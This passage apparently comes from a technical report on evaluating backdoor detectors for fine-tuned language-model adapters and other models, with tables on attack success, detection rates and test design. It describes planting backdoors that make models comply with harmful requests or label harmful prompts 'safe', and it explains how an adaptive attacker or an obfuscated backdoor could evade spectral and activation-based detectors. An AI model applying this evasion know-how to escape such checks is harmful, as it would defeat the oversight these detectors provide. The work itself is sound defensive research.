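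Performance on ordinary tasks needs checking too. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, ToxScreen's backdoored models had an average accuracy within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean controls. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 points. This change might help a detector, but it may come from learning to write negative answers, so a model openly trained to be negative might show it too.

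Poisoning sometimes damaged the whole model. Hughes and colleagues tried a training method meant to keep a poisoned model close to the original on ordinary inputs. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it roughly halved accuracy on those inputs, and the attack succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time. A detector that flags such a model is responding to the damage, so counting it as a detected backdoor would inflate the detection rate.

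The labels that mark models as poisoned can be wrong. NIST, the US standards institute that generated many of TrojAI's models, announced that a software bug had left four models in the first round labelled "poisoned" although their training data contained no trigger. Two were in the public training set and two in the test set. A detector that correctly classified the two test models as clean would have been marked wrong on both.

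### When no backdoor takes hold

Poisoning often fails. The table shows ToxScreen's attack success rates (%) for the strongest backdoor of each type in each base model, with the rates for untriggered prompts in brackets.

| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
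| Labelling harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Negativity about one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Hughes and colleagues describe their backdoors as high-quality, and most are, but their best attempts to plant a negative tone in the 7B and 70B models barely worked. The weaker attempts in each cell presumably include more failures.

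The share of poisoned data doesn't predict which attempts to plant a backdoor will fail. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor when used alone, yet plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They suggest that the model learns from the clean examples that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned ones. The engineers therefore have to measure whether the backdoor works in each model.

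When an attempt to poison a model produces no working backdoor, whether the model counts as positive depends on what the organisation promises to find. It counts if the organisation promises to find adapters that someone has tampered with, because staff would not want to use other adapters from that author. It does not count if the organisation promises only to find backdoors.

The detection rate can change considerably depending on whether it includes every attempt to plant a backdoor or only the attempts that worked. Suppose the engineers train 50 poisoned adapters, of which 40 have working backdoors. The detector flags 36 of those 40 and three of the other ten. Its detection rate is 36/40, or 90%, for working backdoors, but 39/50, or 78%, for all attempts.

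For a backdoor detector, the main detection rate should include only models with a measurable backdoor. Poisoned models without one should go in a separate group rather than count as clean, because a test can miss a backdoor that responds to a slightly different trigger than the intended one. A high flag rate in this group would suggest that the detector responds to poisoned data whether or not that data has any effect.

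The engineers should decide what counts as a successfully poisoned model before they see any detector's scores. For example, they could require the attack's success rate with the trigger to be at least 10 percentage points higher than its rates without the trigger and with random strings, measured on enough prompts to rule out chance. Otherwise they might be tempted to reclassify a model the detector missed as a failed poisoning attempt.

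### The cost of discarding weak attacks

Many researchers go further and discard backdoors that work only some of the time. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 288 models that find and label objects in photographs. Of these, 216 were backdoored, with 18 for each combination of three attack types, two datasets and two model designs. The other 72 were benign, with 18 for each combination of dataset and design.

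A poisoned model entered the test set only if its mean average precision, a 0-to-1 score for how well a model finds and labels objects, was above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. A backdoor that made the model miss half of the objects would probably have been excluded, although it could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

The detector compares how often a model predicts each class of object with how often that class occurs in the training data, and flags the model if the two differ too much. The filter matters because a weaker backdoor may change the predicted frequencies less. The detector caught 204 of the 216 poisoned models, or 94%, but that figure applies only to backdoors that destroy nearly all performance. It also benefits from a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy on the same models.

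Discarding weak backdoors from the test set can greatly inflate the reported detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of strong backdoors and 50% of weak ones, and 60 of 100 working backdoors are weak. If the engineers discard the weak ones, they will report a detection rate of 95%, even though the rate for all 100 is 68%.

TrojAI provides direct evidence because its test team kept the models it left out of its tests. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a public collection of these models. Some were surplus, and others missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, more than the programme used in its tests, and report the results when TrojAI ran its detectors on some of the weaker backdoors.

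The effect of weaker backdoors differed between two rounds. In a round with question-answering models, the official test set required a score of at least 0.75 on triggered inputs, while most of the weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median drop in the detectors' AUROC was less than 0.05. In a round with larger language models, every trigger in the official set had to work more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors all had an AUROC of 1.0 on that set, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did no better than random guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the perfect scores on the official set did not predict the drop.

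Weak backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The engineers should therefore keep the weaker models and report detection rates by backdoor strength, for example with success rates grouped as below 50%, 50% to 95%, and above 95%.

### Benign models that look backdoored

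TrojAI made 19,264 models for its tests. About half contained a trojan, the programme's word for a backdoor, and the clean models needed as much care as the poisoned ones. The models ranged from tiny networks that classify PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

A backdoored image classifier gives a wrong answer when the input contains the trigger. But a badly trained classifier also gives wrong answers, and even a good one can fail on an adversarial example, which is an input optimised to cause an error in an already trained model. Detectors wrongly flagged both problems as backdoors, and Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. The test team responded by making its models as accurate as possible and training them to resist adversarial examples.

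Some clean models still misled the best detectors of at least half the competing teams. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. The test team suspected "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model picks up from ordinary training data and that an attacker could use like a trigger. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows.

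The misjudged models tended to have had stronger training against adversarial examples. That training was a precaution against one kind of false positive and may have contributed to another, though the team did not establish a cause. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models had trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. This is another reason to match controls by dataset, because if a dataset makes every model look suspicious, the matched clean controls will look suspicious too.

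The team checked whether clean models contain such weaknesses by searching for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail. It found some in both clean and poisoned models. Apart from patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, the patches worked at similar rates in both groups, and less often than planted triggers, which almost always work. The team concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to be distorting the programme's results.

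The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the experiment used models from round 11, in which only one of 108 clean models had misled at least half of the teams. The experiment therefore reveals little about the rounds in which such mistakes were common. The final report's own list of lessons also states that natural weaknesses often led to false positives.

The engineers should label such a model as clean, because nobody planted anything in it. If several candidate detectors flag the same clean adapter, they should search it for inputs that reliably cause harmful behaviour and add the result to its label. They can then report separately how many false positives involve a real weakness, since those flags, unlike the others, may still be worth investigating.

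### Splitting the set by family

Before training any models, the engineers should decide which attack families go into the selection set and which go into the final test set. If they divide individual models at random, both sets will contain the same triggers and insertion methods, and the final test will measure only detection of familiar attacks. TrojAI divided its models into a public training set and two hidden sets, but a hidden model can still belong to an attack family that appears in the training set.

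A poisoned model, its matched clean control and its sham must all go in the same set, either the selection set or the final test set. They share a dataset and a seed, so a detector chosen with one of them has an unfair advantage on the others. The two sets should also use different starting setups, meaning different combinations of base model, dataset, settings and seed. Otherwise a detector could do well in the final test because it suits the setups used to choose it.

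### How many models each family needs

The number of models in a family determines how precisely the engineers can measure its detection rate. Suppose they train 50 independent models with working backdoors from one family and the detector flags 45. The estimate is 90%, and an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval. If p is the true detection rate, the probability of at least 45 flags is

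P(X ≥ 45) = Σ C(50, k) p^k (1 − p)^(50 − k), summed from k = 45 to 50

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of 50. The lower limit of the interval is the value of p for which this probability is 2.5%, which is 78%. The upper limit is the value for which the probability of 45 or fewer flags is 2.5%, which is 97%.

The table gives the same calculation for other family sizes, always with 90% of the models flagged.

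| Models in the family | Flagged | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 55% to 100% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% to 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 94% |

Ten models are enough to distinguish a detector that catches nearly everything from one that catches nearly nothing. About 50 are enough to support a useful claim, such as "the detector catches at least three quarters of attacks of this type". Doubling to 100 narrows the confidence interval only from 19 percentage points to 13, so it is usually better to build the extra models from another attack family.

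Wang and colleagues used 18 models per cell, so the intervals are wide. The detector caught all 18 in seven of the 12 cells, which gives an interval from 81% to 100%. In three cells it caught 15, which gives an interval from 59% to 96%. The difference between 18 and 15 may be due to chance. If the detector were equally good at the kinds of attack in two such cells, three misses among their 36 models would all fall in the same cell 23% of the time.

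These intervals assume that the models are independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if 50 adapters come from only five setups.

Sharing controls reduces the number of training runs. Suppose the engineers want six families of 50 poisoned models, three families for selection and three for the final test. With a separate clean control and sham for every poisoned model, they would need 900 runs. They can reduce this to 500 by preparing 50 setups for each half of the set and training five models from each setup: one poisoned model for each of that half's three families, one clean control and one sham. The shams rotate through the three families' triggers, so each trigger appears in 16 or 17 of the 50 shams.

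The engineers should also allow for failures. If a quarter of the attempts in a family produce no working backdoor, they need about 67 to obtain 50 usable models. They should choose the extra setups the same way as the original ones. If they repeated the combinations that had already worked, the family would fill up with whichever backdoors are easiest to plant.

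## Measuring detection of attack types left out of the choice

Splitting the test set by family lets the engineers measure how a detector handles attacks that influenced none of their choices. Researchers often call such attacks "unseen", but they also use the word for attacks in much easier tests.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Suppose the engineers chose their detector using adapters with the trigger phrase from Lelle's study, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". They could then test it on:

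- new examples of the same attack, such as adapters poisoned with the same phrase but trained with other seeds and data;
- a new variant within the family, such as adapters with a different fixed phrase;
- a new family, such as adapters that respond to a style of writing.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report 97% accuracy on new examples. Bulut's reviewer did well on a new variant (redirects to a different destination) but caught no attacks from a new family (backdoored LoRA adapters).

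Some fields test separately on attack types that were in the training data and types that were not. The survey *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) calls these "intra-type" and "cross-type" tests in its field, which detects the masks and printed photographs that people hold up to face recognition cameras. In network security, *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (2022) holds out attack types that differ from the training attacks in tactics and technique, and also holds out different attacks from families in the training data.

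*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) measured all three on the same network traffic. Zaro trained four detectors to separate benign connections from six families of attack and set their thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on other benign traffic. Zaro made variants by searching for changes to packet sizes, timing and other attacker-controlled features that would let known attacks go undetected. These changes at most roughly doubled a typical feature's value. To test a family as new, Zaro removed it from the training data and retrained the detectors. The table gives average detection rates (%) over five runs.

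| Detector | New examples | Altered known attacks | New families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 99.9 | 94.6 | 22.8 |

Zaro had planned to use the altered attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and left out whole attack families only to check that this was reasonable, which it turned out not to be. Random forest and XGBoost, the two best detectors, did equally well on the altered attacks, but random forest caught almost twice as large a share of the new families. The altered attacks therefore could not have shown which of the two to install.

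A left-out family may also closely resemble one that remains in training. All four detectors caught every DDoS attack (a flood of traffic from many machines) after Zaro removed DDoS from training, probably because the training data still included ordinary DoS attacks, which also flood the target. Engineers should leave out such similar families together.

An attack family's name also doesn't show how hard the family will be to detect. XGBoost caught 4% of password-guessing attacks when Zaro left them out of a 2017 traffic collection, and all of them in a 2018 collection.

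### Ways in which a family can be new

A backdoor can depart from familiar ones along at least six axes.

| Axis | Familiar to the engineers | New |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed phrase | Any mention of a particular person |
| Objective | Labelling hostile prompts "benign" | Slipping advertisements into answers |
| Insertion method | Poisoned training data | Direct editing of the weights |
| Training strength | A trigger that nearly always works | A trigger that works one time in ten |
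| Architecture | One design of base model | Another design |
| Task | Filtering prompts | Writing code |

A detector can handle one kind of change in the attack and fail on another. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) tested a detector that looks for a single small change that makes a classifier mislabel most images. Its accuracy was 98.7% on models whose triggers were mostly small patches and 96.9% when the trigger was a colour filter over the whole image, but only 84.6% when the attacker had added noise during training. Accuracy fell to 61.1% on models trained to resist adversarial examples, though the detector had only five images per class in that test. The accuracy of MNTD, a detector that learns from labelled clean and backdoored models, fell from 92.5% to 61.4% when the trigger was a colour filter.

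*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) varied the attack's objective and the models' training. In half of the tests, the trigger sent every image to one target class, and in the other half each class had its own target. Some models were trained in the ordinary way and others to resist adversarial examples. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of three detectors on five image collections. Half of the models were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

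| Detector | One target, ordinary training | Many targets, ordinary training | One target, adversarial training | Many targets, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| UMD | 75.4 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 57.7 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 86.1 |

UMD works with any choice of targets, as its developers intended, but it fails on adversarially trained models. Mirzaei and colleagues designed their own detector, TRODO, with both changes in mind, so its results are good evidence about those two axes but weak evidence about the other four.

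*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the architecture axis, with 16,896 models. Its detector, ArcGen, feeds a learned set of inputs to a model and uses the outputs to classify the model as benign or backdoored. During training, it also learns to discard information in those outputs that reveals the architecture. ArcGen needs labelled benign and backdoored models for training, so it isn't a novelty detector, and the organisation would have to make backdoored models before training it.

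Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen on 256 benign and 256 backdoored models of each of three architectures, then tested it on those architectures and three others. They did this separately for three image collections. Averaged over the collections and two kinds of attack, ArcGen's AUROC was 0.95 on the architectures used in training and 0.84 on the new ones, while MNTD's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

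The average for new architectures depends heavily on which ones the detector was trained on. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on traffic-sign classifiers with eight combinations of training architectures. None included EfficientNetB0, and ArcGen's AUROC on that architecture ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. Testing only one combination could therefore have made the detector look no better than chance or very good.

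Changes along two axes can be worse than either alone. In another experiment, on patch triggers in ImageNet classifiers, the models under test sometimes recognised different objects from the training models. ArcGen's average AUROC was:

| | Same objects | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar architectures | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| New architectures | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Yang and colleagues also tested triggers that were absent from training. One overlays faint stripes on the whole image. ArcGen detected it with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97 on familiar architectures. But the training models had triggers with random patterns, sizes and degrees of transparency, so the stripes are closer to a new variant than to a new family.

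### Leaving a family out of the entire choice

In network security, the usual way to simulate a new attack is to remove each attack class from the training data in turn and test on it, as *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) does. A novelty detector has no attacks in its training data to remove. The engineers have to remove the family from everything they use to choose the detector:

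1. Set aside one family, along with its close relatives and any synthetic attacks that imitate it.
2. Repeat the entire choice of features, settings and candidate using the remaining families.
3. Set the winner's threshold on the calibration set.
4. Score the winner once on the family set aside.
5. Return that family, set aside the next one, and start again from the full list of candidates.

This procedure is nested because each round of the test repeats the whole comparison between candidates. It takes little extra work when a program makes the choices. The candidates train only on benign adapters, so the engineers can score every candidate on every family once, store the scores and calculate each round's result from them. A person's choice is harder to repeat if they made it with a certain attack in mind.

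In face anti-spoofing tests, an attack type left out of training can still influence the choice of settings. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset with 13 types of fake face, whereas earlier tests of unknown attacks had used one or two. The standard test trains a detector on 12 types and 80% of the real faces, then tests it on the remaining type and the remaining real faces. It doesn't specify which data researchers may use to choose settings. *On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020), using another dataset, keeps the left-out type from influencing that choice by removing it from the development set as well.

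Knowledge of attacks can also influence a detector trained without attack images. In *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector only on real faces, but they also asked ChatGPT how fake faces typically differ from real ones and used the edited answers to steer the detector.

A detector that needs no attacks for training can still depend heavily on a single setting. TRODO takes its threshold from a clean model, but it also has a confidence setting, which Mirzaei and colleagues preset at 0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces accuracy on models that read handwritten digits from 91.2% to 74.8%. Of the seven values they tried, 0.5 was the best on four of the five image collections. Choosing the setting again without the test attacks would show how much of the accuracy depends on having the right value.

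### A worked example

Suppose three detectors have these detection rates (%) on four families at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Detector | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 97 | 95 | 20 | 77.75 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 75.75 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 88 | 35 | 60 | 68.25 | 35 |

If the engineers choose by the overall mean, they install A and promise a detection rate of 77.75%. The nested procedure tests whether that rate holds for an attack family left out of the choice. For each family, the next table shows which detector is chosen without it and how well that detector then detects it. The table covers two rules, one choosing the detector with the highest mean on the other three families and the other choosing the detector whose worst result on them is highest.

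| Family left out | Chosen by mean | Its detection rate | Chosen by worst family | Its detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 80 | B | 80 |
| 2 | B | 78 | B | 78 |
| 3 | C | 35 | B | 75 |
| 4 | A | 20 | A | 20 |
| Mean | | 53.25 | | 63.25 |

With the mean rule, the engineers can expect to detect about 53% of attacks from a new family, far below the estimate of 77.75%. This is because a detector is most likely to be chosen when the family it detects worst is left out. Without family 3, C has a mean of 79.3%, against 76% for B and 72% for A. Without family 4, A's mean rises to 97%.

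The worst-family rule does better here because it picks B three times and A once. But it can't prevent the failure on family 4 either, because nothing about families 1 to 3 suggests that A has a weakness.

The figures of 53.25% and 63.25% describe the two ways of choosing a detector, not any one detector. The engineers will use all four families to choose the detector they install, so it may do somewhat better on a fifth family. Rotation also uses every family in the choice at some point, which leaves none for a final test. The organisation with six families could rotate all of them and get six results, or keep its division into three for selection and three for the final test. The division gives only three results, but they apply to the detector that staff will use.

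### Choosing by mean or by worst family

The mean over families suits an organisation that expects all the families to be equally common. Pooling all the attacks would give the largest family the most weight. Zaro's XGBoost detector caught 40% of new attacks on average over the six families, but 70% when each family was weighted by its number of connections, because it caught nearly all the DoS and DDoS attacks, which were by far the most numerous.

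A detector's result on its worst family matters more if attackers can find out which detector is in use. An attacker who knows the organisation uses A will choose family 4, making A's results on the other families irrelevant. For screening adapters from strangers, B is the safer choice, even though its mean is two points lower.

A few unlucky results can make the worst-family rule misleading. Suppose a detector truly catches 90% of attacks in each of ten families, and the engineers test it on 50 models from each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 83% on average, just by chance. The engineers should therefore report the worst result with its confidence interval.

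The rule also fails if no candidate can detect one of the families. In *Physics-Guided Spoof Trace Disentanglement for Generic Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020), a detector trained on 12 other types of fake caught none of the faces disguised with make-up, which look much like ordinary faces. Jiang and colleagues' detector also did worst on this type, with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with an average of 0.83 over 14 types and 0.99 for mannequins. If every candidate catches between 0% and 3% of such a family, choosing by the worst family picks a candidate based on noise. It is better to choose by the worst family that at least one candidate can detect, and still report the results for the family that none can.

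### Why the number of families limits the conclusion

Training more models per family makes each family's detection rate more precise, but it gives no information about other families. In the example, the mean rule's detection rates on the four left-out families were 80%, 78%, 35% and 20%. A 95% confidence interval for their average (a t-interval) runs from 5% to 102%, which covers almost every possible value. It would be just as wide if each of these rates came from 10,000 models.

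Suppose the four families were drawn at random from all those attackers might use, and the engineers had chosen the detector without using them. A fifth family drawn the same way would be equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, so there is a one in five chance that the detector would do worse on it than on any of the first four. If the four families influenced the choice, the chance is probably higher.

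The engineers can also set a standard, such as catching at least 70% of a family, and count how many families meet it. If all four do, the bound for zero false alarms applies with families in place of benign adapters, so the detector could still fail on up to 53% of families. It would take 59 families without a failure to bring that figure below 5%.

Even these modest claims are too strong, because the families in a test set are the ones that somebody thought of and managed to build, not a random sample.

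### Two studies with trusted data only

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if the output looks normal. Two studies of this method are similar to the organisation's situation because their detectors are fitted only to trusted data. However, those detectors are applied to single inputs rather than to the whole adapters that the organisation judges.

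In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names from each group. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activity is from its average on trusted examples, taking account of the usual spread.

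The task needed new names because the original version used only Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. With more names, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every dataset but one.

The faulty rules were new to the detectors, since none had influenced the fitting. Each dataset has its own rule, so comparing datasets shows how detection varies with the task and the objective. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic, but only 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment. On three other datasets, the model had not properly learned to switch rules in the test, so there was little to detect.

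The average over those seven datasets is 0.80. If the five kinds of arithmetic count as one family, it falls to 0.65. The second figure is a better guide to performance on an unfamiliar task.

How the detector is chosen also affects the reported results. Johnston and colleagues give an average and a best AUROC for each dataset, where the best is from the detector that scored highest on the test questions. For sentiment on the other model, Mistral 7B, the average is 0.49 and the best is 0.76. An engineer without examples of the faulty rule could not identify that detector.

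The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the model's error on each input rises and falls, without looking at internal activity. Errors on inputs that rely on the same internal mechanism should rise and fall together, so the method flags a new input if its errors don't follow those of the trusted inputs.

They compared it with detectors of unusual internal activity on three backdoors in a small language model. A tag in the prompt triggers the simple backdoor, and a biography of a software engineer triggers the contextual one. Training for the obfuscated one included a penalty that made normal and triggered activity hard to tell apart. The table gives AUROCs for the fully trained backdoors.

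| Detector | Simple | Contextual | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Functional attribution (their method) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

All three backdoors were new to the fitted detectors, and they mainly show how well the detectors handle changes in trigger and training method. An engineer who had only the simple backdoor to test with might have installed the autoencoder, which does worse than chance on the other two. Functional attribution did well on all three, but this was expected because Lyons Keenan and colleagues designed it to avoid the weakness that the obfuscated backdoor exploits.

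For image classifiers, they tested seven attacks on up to four image collections. They rated each defence on a scale where 1 means that it stops every attack at no cost to ordinary accuracy and 0.5 means that it changes nothing. They tried three ways of combining an input's correlations with the trusted inputs:

| Way of combining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
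| Plain average | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.888 |
| By class, correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.908 |
| By class, concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |

These figures allow a nested test that leaves out one image collection at a time instead of one attack family. Choosing by the highest mean on the other three collections selects concordance every time except when Tiny-ImageNet is left out. In that case correlation has a slightly higher mean, 0.934 against 0.932, and scores 0.831 on Tiny-ImageNet. The nested mean is 0.907, slightly below concordance's mean of 0.928 across all four collections but well above the 0.833 of the best competing defence.

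On CIFAR-10, correlation has the highest mean whichever of the seven attacks is left out. The choice therefore depended on the images and not on the attack, which the engineers would have missed if they had varied only which attack they left out.

### What to report in place of AUROC alone

AUROC equals the detection rate averaged over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. False positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average, but they may be the only ones the organisation can accept. Suppose 2% of benign adapters score higher than every attack, and the other 98% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.98, but the detector catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

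Zaro found this pattern in two detectors trained only on benign traffic. All six attack families were new to them, and the thresholds were again set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Family | Isolation forest: AUROC | Isolation forest: detection | Autoencoder: AUROC | Autoencoder: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 0.884 | 0.3% | 0.855 | 4.7% |
| DDoS | 0.883 | 0.0% | 0.959 | 0.6% |
| Port scans | 0.973 | 61.0% | 0.974 | 17.9% |
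| Password guessing | 0.867 | 0.0% | 0.886 | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 0.747 | 1.7% | 0.780 | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 0.915 | 0.0% | 0.951 | 0.0% |
| Mean | 0.878 | 10.5% | 0.901 | 4.6% |

Zaro attributes this to the many odd but harmless connections in benign traffic, since a detector must score an attack above nearly all of them to catch it at this threshold. The autoencoder has a higher mean AUROC than the other detector but catches less than half as many attacks. Engineers who rank candidates by AUROC should therefore check the top detector's detection rate at the threshold they intend to use.

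That threshold must be the same for every family. Jiang and colleagues tested every type of fake against the same real faces, but the error rate on those faces changes from type to type, so the threshold apparently changed too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires labelled attacks. For practical use, they suggest setting it from the trusted data, for instance at a 5% false positive rate.

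For each detector, the engineers should report:

- the detection rate for every left-out family at one false positive rate, fixed in advance, with the number of models and a confidence interval;
- the false positive rate measured on further benign adapters at the same threshold;
- the mean over families and the worst family, side by side;
- the axes along which each family was new, and any choices it influenced;
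- the results of separate training runs.

Reporting each run separately matters because an average can hide that a detector works in some runs and fails in others. When port scans were left out of training, Zaro's random forest caught more than 80% of them in two runs and about a quarter in the other three, so its average of 48% wasn't close to the result of any run.

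## Why attacks written by the detector's designer mislead

Leaving out one attack family at a time shows how a detector handles a family that influenced none of the choices. But if the engineers who built the detector also wrote all the families, every family reflects their ideas about what a backdoor looks like. The detector can do well on each left-out family and still miss attacks written by other people.

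### Perfect accuracy on familiar attacks

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues revised the adapter detector that had classified 97% of its test adapters correctly. The revised version made no mistakes in its tests on three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma).

The detector still reads only the weights in layer 21, and within that layer the four matrices of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words in the text. For each matrix, it computes the weight change ΔW and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the strengths of the change in its separate directions. It then calculates five statistics:

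- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(Σσᵢ²), which is the overall size of the change;
- the energy concentration, σ₁/Σσᵢ, which is the share of the strongest direction;
- the spectral entropy, −Σpᵢ log pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, which is high when the change is spread evenly over many directions;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

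The detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices, which gives 20 features. Its first version added the matrices together, so it had only five.

The results depend on how the calibration and test adapters compare. The table describes the data for each model family.

| | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Benign adapters | 400 | 50 |
| Poisoned adapters | 100 | 50 |
| Trigger types | Rare words; contextual phrases | The same two |
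| Share of poisoned data | 1%, 3% or 5% | The same three |
| Benign tasks | Public instruction and reasoning datasets | Tasks that also occur in calibration |

The test therefore measures how well the detector recognises new adapters, not new attacks. The detector caught all 50 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the 50 benign ones, so with 95% confidence its detection rate is above 94% and its false positive rate is below 5.8%. Both bounds apply only to adapters made in the same way as those tested. Like the first version, the detector trains on labelled poisoned adapters, and it needs a new labelled set for each model family.

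The team could run harder tests on the same adapters with almost no extra work. It could calibrate with rare-word triggers and test on contextual ones, or leave the 1% adapters out of calibration. It could also leave out all the benign adapters for one task, to see whether the detector flags an unfamiliar task as a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the method assumes a non-adaptive attacker, one who doesn't try to evade it. An adaptive attacker could spread the weight change over more directions. For example, a backdoored matrix with singular values of 9, 1, 1 and 1 has an energy concentration of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.84. Four equal values of 4.58 would keep the Frobenius norm at 9.17 but lower the concentration to 0.25 and raise the entropy to 1.39. The team expects this to make the backdoor somewhat less effective, but leaves open by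 how much.

### One idea behind the attack and the detector

A designer who believes backdoors have a certain property will look for that property and will probably write attacks that have it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' features rely on a backdoor being simple enough to concentrate the weight change. Their example is an adapter that answers "HACKED" whenever the input contains a certain word, and a fixed one-word answer is about as simple as a response can be. An adapter that slips a relevant advertisement into each answer has to do something more complicated, so its weight change may be less concentrated.

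The planted word was visible in the weights. The team took the strongest direction of change in one matrix and listed the 20 words it favoured most. No benign adapter's list included "HACK" or a variant. In adapters trained on 5% poisoned data, the first such word ranked about fifth on average, but at 1% the list almost never contained one.

The idea of concentration looked perfect on attacks made by the people who proposed it, but it was a poor guide to the other backdoors that Lelle tested. On 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters, statistics that measure concentration directly had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, while the average size of the weight change reached 0.98. Lelle considers the hypothesis "decisively rejected", which goes too far, because spectral entropy in one part of the network reached 0.92 in the predicted direction. The two studies also used different tasks and base models.

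The backdoor can also be somewhere the designer isn't looking. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the outputs of selected parts with those of a clean adapter. The trigger initially worked on 73% of hostile prompts. Replacing the output of one attention matrix never brought this below 47%, but replacing an output in the feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, reduced it to 3%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector reads only attention matrices. It might still detect side effects in those matrices, but it would have nothing to read in an adapter that changes only the feed-forward part.

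The attacks may mislead if the designer would use the same words to explain how the attacks work and why the detector catches them. To check, the engineers can state their hypothesis in one sentence and build a working backdoor that contradicts it. For this detector, the backdoor could have a varied response and be trained into the feed-forward part only.

### How much it helps to know the trigger

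Lelle also built a detector that runs the adapter, and measured how much the detector benefits from knowledge of the attack. The trigger was again "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standards document. The detector puts other phrases, called probes, in front of hostile prompts and records how often the adapter answers "benign".

It summarises the results with the mean acceptance rate over all probes and the gap between that mean and the highest rate. A large gap means that one phrase has an unusual effect.

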